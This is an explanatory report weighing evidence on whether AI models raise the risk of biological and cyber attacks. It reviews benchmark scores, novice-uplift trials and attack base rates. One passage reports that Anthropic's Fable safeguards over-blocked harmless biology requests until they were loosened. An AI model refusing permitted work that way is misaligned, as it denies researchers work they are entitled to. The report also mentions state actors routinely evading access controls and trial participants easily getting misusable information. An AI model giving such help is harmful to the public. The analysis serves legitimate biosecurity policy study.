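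Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, disputes sceptics' earlier argument that a language model only repeats what a search engine can find. He told the publication Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a combined answer from a model and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success. Götting was shocked that a model could beat most expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, which seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. He came to suspect that people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect many scattered facts, whereas a model can hold all the facts at once. If he is right, written sources contain more practical know-how than biologists assumed. Hand skills such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid without contamination would still require practice.

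Götting also pointed out that most tests cover producing a pathogen, while researchers know less about how much AI helps with the planning and logistics of an attack. The companies' results could therefore understate the total uplift, even if they overstate what novices can do in a laboratory.

Amodei's last step is to add up the risk over many people and several years. If AI could guide any of the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out a successful attack, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade. If each person's chance were one in ten billion, the total would be about 0.2% a year, or 2% over a decade. The calculation shows that a very rare motive could be enough to create a serious risk, but not how rare the motive is, because researchers have no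 way to measure such a small probability for each person.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that biological weapons may not appeal to violent people, because the weapons could infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims and do not fit military-style fantasies. A process that takes months may also demand more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do prepare for a long time, and that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would have a reason to choose biological weapons. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as the ability becomes widespread.

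In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped five potential cases of people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). In two of them, people sought help with research that makes dangerous viruses more capable. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the people blocked included scientists. Their intentions were hard to establish. Anthropic linked the cases to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its access controls, but said they were not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases are stronger support for the concern about AI helping skilled teams than for the concern about disturbed loners.

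### How fast ability is rising

People who hold this view expect today's limits to disappear quickly. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean the effective computing power behind a leading model grows roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. Amodei has studied how computing power affects ability since he worked at OpenAI, and he describes the improvement as smooth and predictable.

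METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks ability more directly. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

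Amodei expects AI to speed up its own development as well. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and in early 2026 he thought that within one or two years models might be able to build their successors without human help. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate from November 2026 that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times.

METR measures mainly software tasks, so applying its trend to biological weapons is a judgement. A model can run a program and find out within seconds whether it works, while a biological experiment may take days and depend on equipment and manual skill. There is some evidence of fast progress in biology too. For example, models reached expert-level virology scores years before most surveyed experts expected. But good scores have not yet led to a clear laboratory benefit for novices. Later models may help novices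 more than the mid-2025 models in the trial did, but no measurement supports the assumption that practical skill will rise tenfold a year.

Amodei applies much of the same reasoning to cyberattacks, some of which AI has already led, including large-scale espionage for a state. He worries more about biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. A disease can spread by itself, while a government has to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for a large population.

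### AI agents and biological design tools

Besides language models, attackers could use AI biological design tools, which could allow them to make something worse than a known disease. One such tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. Working out a single structure used to take months or years of laboratory work. But these tools are difficult to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results.

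AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with other software, could take over much of that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent could choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, interpret the results and decide what to do next. The agent might eventually send instructions to a cloud laboratory, where automated equipment runs experiments for remote customers. The Forum expects this to give less skilled people access to existing biological abilities, and to let experts design more dangerous threats than they could alone.

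The Forum cites evaluations in which agents have already selected and operated several biological tools, and it expects agents to coordinate longer projects in the near future. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects researchers to start sending their questions to such agents over the next few years. Automated laboratories still cannot handle many complex procedures from start to finish.

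Biologists have also begun to make viruses that AI designed. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens describe this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The work did not show that AI can design a virus that spreads between people and causes severe disease, which is a much harder problem, or that an amateur could build one.

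The Stanford result nevertheless gave biosecurity researchers a reason to argue for early action. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for building several layers of defence before the ability to make AI-enabled weapons becomes undeniable, and thinks there is still time to do so. Earlier in 2026, researchers from six universities warned that AI models could design viral genomes and forecast how pathogens evolve, and that developers often released new biological models without basic safety assessments. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports that one AI safety expert fears a sudden advance in biology like the one Claude Mythos brought to hacking.

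Safeguards on chatbots would only partly address this danger, because an attacker with enough training could use a biological design tool without help from Claude or ChatGPT. Most of these tools are open source, so their developers cannot withdraw them. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available.

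Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Existing organisms might be unable to break them down, so they could spread unchecked. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI far more capable than today's might shorten that period, but he acknowledges great uncertainty about the timing and the effects.

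### Whether companies gain from alarm

AI companies could benefit from warning about their own products. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon sounds powerful to customers and investors, and a large company may find costly safety rules easier to follow than a small competitor would. Outsiders also have reason to be cautious about these warnings because the companies choose most of the tests and publish the results.

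Amodei's essay partly addresses the question of motive. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, which reduces its profits, and he worries that competitors will save money by removing theirs. He also acknowledges that sceptics of the risks may be right and favours starting with disclosure rules for companies, although he thinks it may soon be time for laws aimed specifically at biological weapons. A company could still consider a reputation for safety worth the 5%, so the expense does not settle the question.

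Strict safeguards can also drive away legitimate users. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed Fable 5 in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the safeguards were stopping too much harmless work. The model still blocked virology and toxicology work that could have harmful uses.

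Commercial interest can lead a company to understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Declaring that a model has crossed the upper threshold would commit Anthropic to stronger safeguards, and Mowshowitz complains that the company made that threshold harder to reach. University researchers and biosecurity non-profits share many of the companies' concerns and don't sell AI models. But they cannot fully check the companies' results unless they can test the models with the safeguards removed.

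## The view that catastrophic attacks will stay rare for many years

Many people who work in biosecurity accept that AI models contain a great deal of biological knowledge, but still expect catastrophic attacks to remain rare. Olvera makes this case in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, based on interviews she conducted for the Golden Gate Institute for AI with professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. Her interviewees think biological weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to most purposes. She concludes that AI may change this less in the near term than headlines suggest. Some cybersecurity researchers are similarly calm, because past cyberattacks have done only modest damage relative to the world economy.

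These sceptics seldom give dates either, but their view amounts to a low annual probability. Biology experts put the baseline chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one would reach 50% after about 230 years. A person can therefore expect such attacks to stay rare for decades even if AI keeps improving, as long as they think better AI will not raise the annual rate very much.

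### Why few attackers want biological weapons

An attacker cannot control how fast a contagious disease spreads, and it can reach people the attacker never meant to harm. A government or armed group could try to vaccinate its own side first, but that would be hard to hide and would reveal the plan. Olvera argues that people who want to cause harm still weigh costs and benefits, and that a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack would serve almost any practical aim better because it is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

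Attackers' past choices fit this argument. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* covers 779 attacks, of which 40% mainly involved explosives and 33% incendiary devices. Even attackers who use unconventional weapons usually don't choose biological ones. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by violent groups and individuals found 434 events with chemical agents between 1990 and 2020, and 123 with biological ones.

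These figures do not show why attackers avoid biological weapons. Attackers may think spreading a disease would not serve their cause, or they may find a bomb easier to make. AI could weaken the second reason but not the first.

People who already have the skills can help show whether attacks are rare because few people are able to carry them out or because few want to. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science a year, according to Transformer. At that rate, it has produced about a quarter of a million since 2001, and Olvera counts no fatal bioterrorist attack after that year. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon."

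However, biologists with doctorates are not a random sample of the population. Amodei points out that most of them have careers to lose. He also doubts that the people who worry him most weigh costs and benefits. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says that most individual attackers are disturbed, so their behaviour is almost by definition unpredictable and irrational. Someone who wants to kill everyone also has less reason to avoid a weapon that nobody can aim. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) names several groups with that aim. The argument from intent is therefore more convincing for governments and political movements than for lone attackers and apocalyptic cults.

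### The record of biological attacks

Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The nonfatal incidents on her list include an attempt to influence a local election by making voters ill, a release of fruit flies to damage California's crops, and two attempts to send poison by post.

Other researchers use wider definitions and find more incidents, but few deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. It also lists 24 "biocrimes" between 1990 and 2015, with a single death. Many of these incidents were hoaxes or threats. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The totals vary several-fold between sources, so a base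 rate for attempts depends heavily on what the researcher counts as an attempt, though the very low number of deaths depends on this much less.

Chemical terrorism has killed more people, but still few. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 incidents and 44 deaths over half a century. That total is approximate, because the dataset lists 7 deaths for the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, half the number usually given.

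The record for governments is much worse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of confirmed or possible biological warfare between 1915 and 2000, and one Japanese attack in China led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of these cases came before the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and most of the countries responsible have since closed their programmes. The reassuring numbers therefore apply to terrorists and criminals, and are little help in predicting what a state might do in a major war.

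### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the sceptics' main example of a group with both motive and resources. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

The cult sprayed what its members believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, and nobody was harmed. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, attributes the failure to several separate mistakes: the bacteria were too weak to cause disease, the cult had prepared them badly, and its equipment could not spread them. She argues that the cult's experts were qualified on paper but had no experience with these steps.

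When the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead, it killed 14 people. It had produced enough gas to kill far more, but again failed at delivery. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult's members "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how." Transformer estimates that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if the cult had kept to its original plan.

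Practitioners conclude from Aum's failure that money and scientific training are not enough without practical experience, but the same history can support the opposite view. If Aum failed because nobody in the group noticed its mistakes, a model good at troubleshooting might have helped the group find some of them. Transformer suggests that today's models and agents, which already handle some kinds of logistics well, might have helped with the delivery. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting on Olvera's essay, wrote that the cult showed "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat.

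Aum is a single case, and it only partly fits the argument from intent. Its leaders wanted a biological weapon despite the disadvantages Olvera lists. But when that proved too difficult, they used a chemical one, as she would predict.

### Why AI might not make biology more attractive

Olvera accepts that AI makes some steps of a biological attack easier. Language models can explain difficult research and help with planning and coordination, and biological design tools reduce the expertise needed to design changes to a virus. But she argues that much of this help is just as useful to someone planning a bombing, a chemical attack or a cyberattack. An attacker comparing the options may therefore still prefer the one that looked best before AI.

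Suppose a bomb plot has a 30% chance of success and a biological plot has a 1% chance. If AI doubles both, the chances become 60% and 2%, and the bomb is still 30 times as likely to work. Attackers who care only about the chance of success would have no reason to switch to biological weapons.

The example also shows two limits of the argument. First, anyone already committed to a biological attack has become twice as likely to succeed, even if nobody else changes plans. Second, AI may help more with some weapons than others. Many people without specialist training have made bombs, so expert advice may add little there, but it could add much more in biology, where expertise is scarce. If AI raised the biological plot's chance of success to 20% and the bomb's only to 35%, an attacker who wanted the highest death toll might well switch to biology.

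Olvera's claim is about the present. She writes that AI "doesn't yet significantly change the calculus" for someone who wants to cause harm.

### What researchers believed in December 2024

The most thorough sceptical review of the research is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and twelve colleagues released in December 2024. They concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time did "not pose an immediate risk."

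They found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. In the first, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots, and the researchers concluded that chatbots could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet. The research organisation RAND included such a group in a study of 45 people, as did OpenAI in a study of 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't fully explain its methods.

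A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect, especially in a study of 45 people. Peppin and his co-authors acknowledged that the samples were small and that later models might do better. Their main complaint was that researchers were testing access to information, an early step, and had not shown how it affected the chance of a successful attack.

They also thought biological design tools had serious weaknesses. AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for some drug-design work than structures measured in the laboratory. Much of the data for training such tools was expensive or private, so they expected progress to be slower and less regular than in other areas of AI.

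Parts of this assessment are now outdated. Within months, a model matched leading virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, which is much closer to practical work than looking up facts. The June 2025 version of the review reached the same conclusion as the original, but noted that it was unclear whether newer models were reaching the companies' risk levels. AI agents can now operate several biological tools, which weakens the argument that only specialists can use these tools.

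The tools have also improved. Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about global risks, that researchers had used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The most unusual genome differed by 7% from any known in nature. The viruses worked in the laboratory, and Moulange said they outperformed the best natural ones. Bacteriophages are much simpler to design and test than a virus that causes a human epidemic, but the result is hard to reconcile with the review's description of brittle tools and slow progress.

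The review's argument about the rest of the chain has held up better. In 2024 the review reported no known experiment linking better information to success at later steps. Active Site has since tested for such a link in a trial and found no clear benefit for novices. The review still called it "irresponsible" to dismiss the danger as imaginary, and described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat."

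### Past damage from cyberattacks

John Halstead of GovAI made the same argument about hacking in *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (Transformer, autumn 2025). He said his team was sympathetic to "cyber-chill takes," partly because the base rate of damage is low. The 2017 NotPetya attack, possibly the costliest ever, caused about $10 billion in damage. Other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions.

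Halstead and Righetti later worked out the base rate for one type of attack, self-spreading programs that destroy or lock data. Two such programs have each caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, which implies about a 13% chance of such an attack each year and an average annual loss of around $1 billion. That average is about a twentieth of the cybercrime losses victims reported to the FBI for 2025. AI could therefore greatly increase losses from fraud and other everyday crime without any single attack being catastrophic.

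Historical damage figures are unreliable, especially for older attacks. Published estimates put the damage from SoBig and another worm of the early 2000s at $65 billion and $67 billion, far above the figure for NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti consider most such estimates unreliable because they are published without calculations and sometimes come from consultancies that may benefit from large numbers. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

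Halstead also thought that the most damaging attacks would require exceptional ability, because an attacker has to carry out many different tasks in unfamiliar systems. He thought an AI that could break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI," meaning an AI that can match people at almost any mental task. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was also unworried in 2025. He expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws before releasing their software, although he called the period before then "kind of scary."

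Lack of intent may also keep catastrophic cyberattacks rare. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Leading states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside open conflict. Less capable groups would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, so AI help with a single technical step would not be enough.

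Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected in the same Transformer article that past losses are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology, and that people might feel safer than they are because no data exist on how systems fail when AI is used in these new ways. Part of Halstead's case soon became outdated. When he and Righetti surveyed experts before the release of Claude Mythos, the median expert expected AI to let many moderately skilled hackers build elite exploits by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. In July 2026, the two researchers wrote that both forecasts "now appear conservative." They also estimated that the worst attacks of 2017 could have caused about $100 billion in damage with modest changes to their code. The base rate is still a useful starting point, but future losses could exceed the largest so far.

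### How much reassurance the record can give

A short period without disasters is compatible with quite different levels of risk. If the chance of a biological attack with 100,000 deaths were 0.3% a year, the chance of no such attack in 40 years would be 89%. At 1.5% a year, five times as high, it would still be 55%. The absence of such an attack since the 1980s is therefore only mild evidence for the lower figure.

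Past death counts can also mislead, because rare events may account for most of the total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, which found that an attack with ten times as many deaths is only about three times less likely. Under that pattern, the chance that an attack kills more than N people is roughly 1 divided by the square root of N, so about 0.3% of attacks would kill more than 100,000. One such attack would kill more people than 20,000 repetitions of the anthrax letters. Most American deaths from terrorism happened on a single day, 11 September 2001, and the average over earlier years would have given little warning.

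When applied to biology, the formula gives results that depend heavily on the assumed frequency of attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, which gives a 0.3% annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths. That happens to match the experts' baseline. But most incidents kill nobody. Counting only fatal attacks, at a rate of one every 40 years, lowers the annual chance to about 0.008%. Both estimates extrapolate from small attacks to death tolls far beyond the data.

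The record also comes from a period when few people had the necessary skills. In Righetti's scenario, AI gives 2 million more science and engineering graduates the ability to make a virus. If the one fatal attack in 40 years came from a pool of 150,000 biology PhDs, all capable of it, and the newly capable graduates attacked at the same rate per person, there would be a fatal attack about every three years. Under the same formula, the annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths would rise to about 0.1%.

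This probability is still low, but it is more than ten times the previous one, even if the graduates are no more violent than the PhDs. A rate based on one event could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The main suspect in the anthrax case also worked in a biodefence laboratory, so the calculation may overestimate the risk from people without such access.

Defending against biological attacks may also be expensive. In *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, oliviahelens criticises another writer, Mahajan, for arguing that the economics of biological weapons work against individuals. She notes that biologists rebuilt a virus in 2017 for about $100,000, whereas developing a new vaccine or antiviral drug costs billions. The comparison leaves out the skills and facilities those biologists already had, and a single vaccine can protect against many attacks. Even so, an attacker's costs could fall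 much faster than a defender's.

### The practitioners' reply and what would change their minds

Practitioners would object most to the assumption that AI can make millions of graduates capable of an attack. An attacker has to complete every step, so help with one step still leaves the others. Many steps depend on tacit knowledge and laboratory access. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina makes this argument in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), where she discusses the five cases of suspected misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The cases show that some people want this kind of help. But in her view, Claude only gave them knowledge faster, and they would still have needed to grow, modify and handle dangerous organisms. She expects such physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

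Biology may also limit the worst outcomes. Jetelina explains that viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious, because a virus that kills its hosts quickly has less chance to spread. Overcoming this trade-off is very hard, though not impossible. Olvera adds that weapons based on engineered pathogens remain unproven.

She also thinks that public debate exaggerates the danger because the people who know most about it work in laboratories and government agencies and rarely write about it. Advocacy groups write about it instead, and they have an incentive to emphasise the worst cases. She may be right about the public debate, but not all practitioners share her interviewees' confidence. The specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought the risk would be much higher if AI could match a top virology team.

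Batalis is more cautious about what the record can prove. She told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, compared with a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. With so few cases, researchers cannot easily tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has prevented attacks.

Olvera names several developments that would weaken her argument. One is the ability to design a pathogen that affects only people of a particular ancestry or sex, which Amodei also fears. Such a pathogen would be easier to aim, and some groups might find it more attractive. Another is large economic upheaval, which could leave more people angry or desperate enough to consider such weapons. Either could happen without AI getting any better at teaching laboratory skills.

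Automated laboratories would remove a different obstacle, the difficulty of passing on practical expertise. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually make this much easier. Today's automated systems still need experts to calibrate them for each new task. Olvera expects that no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps for a customer, but this depends on regulation governments have not yet put in place.

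## What trials show about help for novices and for trained people

Language models now outscore most virologists on written tests, and few people on either side of the debate dispute this. The two sides disagree about whether someone who uses such a model can do more in a laboratory. In trials with beginners, AI helped a great deal with problems solved on a computer but little or not at all with tasks in a real laboratory. The published trials with trained biologists cover only written plans.

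### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Experts wrote its troubleshooting questions, which include images. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. A random guess would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten.

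The developers tested virologists on questions in their own specialties that they had not seen before. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. On average, they answered about 22% correctly. This score understates how well they solve problems at work, partly because one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong, and partly because at work they have more time, can ask each other for advice and can repeat an experiment.

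In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Newer models score much higher than the average expert, but they have improved little since spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026, according to Anthropic. In September, Anthropic reported that its later models Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored between 55% and 59% on an updated version of the test. The update alone moved the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 by three or four points in opposite directions, so small differences between models mean little. *Bio hazards*, a press article, gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models and compares it with the performance of teams of top virologists.

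The models may still be getting better at biology even though their test scores have leveled off. Specialists who tried Mythos 5 in June called it the strongest model they had evaluated, although it scored about the same as Mythos Preview on the test. The test showed that models had overtaken most experts at this kind of question, but it no longer separates the newest models from each other.

It also measures how a model responds to a well-written question from an expert. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, judge the answer and apply it by hand. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded that developers' biological tests made AI-enabled weapons plausible but were not strong evidence that amateurs could build them. It thought answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do the physical work.

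### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use the information AI models can provide. The researchers, many from SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, gave participants problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some problems took participants up to 13 hours.

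Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks that involved coding. Most did a single task, with or without AI.

Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three. Novices with AI averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to *Bio hazards*, higher than the virologists' 22%.

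The models often did better on their own than the novices using them, so some participants must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. The models' safeguards were a smaller obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

The study has several weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, participants knew when they were using AI, and some had evaluated language models before. The design also probably made AI look less useful than it was, because in an expert-level virology task the researchers gave all participants the paper describing the method, so those without AI did not have to find it. Even the low end of the interval is a large effect, and the result is good evidence that by mid-2025 AI could substantially help beginners with the parts of biology that people can do at a desk.

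The 2024 RAND and OpenAI trials found no significant benefit for people planning attacks, although some of RAND's participants had trouble because the models refused their requests. Those trials used different tasks from Zhang and colleagues' study, so comparing the results cannot show exactly how much the models improved.

### The Active Site trial

The largest study of whether this kind of help carries over to a laboratory is Active Site's *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It involved 153 people and ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks between June and August 2025. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

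The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI, as well as safety training, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques.

The trial's five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and another task was measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not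 know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

On narrower measures, the AI group did somewhat better. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who gave up. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

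Since few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped. They did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

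The trial did not show gains on individual tasks multiplying into a much larger gain over a whole project. If the three core tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 times on each would raise the chance of completing all three by 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or almost threefold. The model's estimate for the three together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task are often good at the others, so the tasks were not independent. AI also helped with some tasks more than others.

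### Where the novices struggled

AI was most useful for growing cells, where participants could get clear step-by-step instructions. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences and recommending specific materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

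Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Laboratory work depends partly on what people see and do with their hands, which video can show better than text. The AI group's confidence that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

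Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and the trial's results. Beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. They may also have been inexperienced with AI. On average, they sent the models 23 messages a day, but 40% of participants never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The researchers found no sign that people who used AI more did better at growing cells.

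Both problems could shrink, because newer models may make fewer mistakes for a beginner to miss and people are getting more practice with AI. Neither change would teach someone to handle equipment, so the trial is a poor guide to how quickly novices will improve.

### What so few successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial was likely to miss a moderate benefit. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

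Novices with AI succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of novices without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Of the 77 people given AI, 4 completed the core tasks, which puts the 95% interval for the success rate at about 1% to 13%. This is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable 40% of such beginners to complete those tasks in eight weeks. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster had expected 27%, which the trial also makes very unlikely.

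Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling is harder to judge because he was not writing only about laboratory work. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling.

The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials secretly. They did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them, so someone who completed all three might still be unable to carry out a whole project alone. But a real attacker could spend more than 156 hours on the work, study at home, get advice from other people and use software designed for biology. The trial's rules prevented most of these things.

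Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, discussed these limits in a post for METR (2026). He thinks the trial suggests that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores, but says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI can help people outside them.

### Two smaller laboratory studies

Before Active Site published its results, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a similar experiment with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The employees' task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

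On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and say it was too small to produce statistically significant results.

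The researchers' observations of how people used AI are more informative than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could also use video and sound, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, but volunteers then complained that the answers were too long and slowed them down.

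Anthropic also ran a laboratory study. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, but says that everyone, including the people with only the internet, "did surprisingly well on all tasks." If most people succeed without AI, there is little room for AI to improve the result.

Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, because its core tasks were so hard that almost nobody completed all of them, with or without AI. The clearest difference between the groups was in growing cells, which a little over half of the people without AI managed. A study is most likely to detect a benefit when its task is neither too easy nor too hard, but researchers have found it difficult to judge a task's difficulty in advance.

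### Why trained people may gain first

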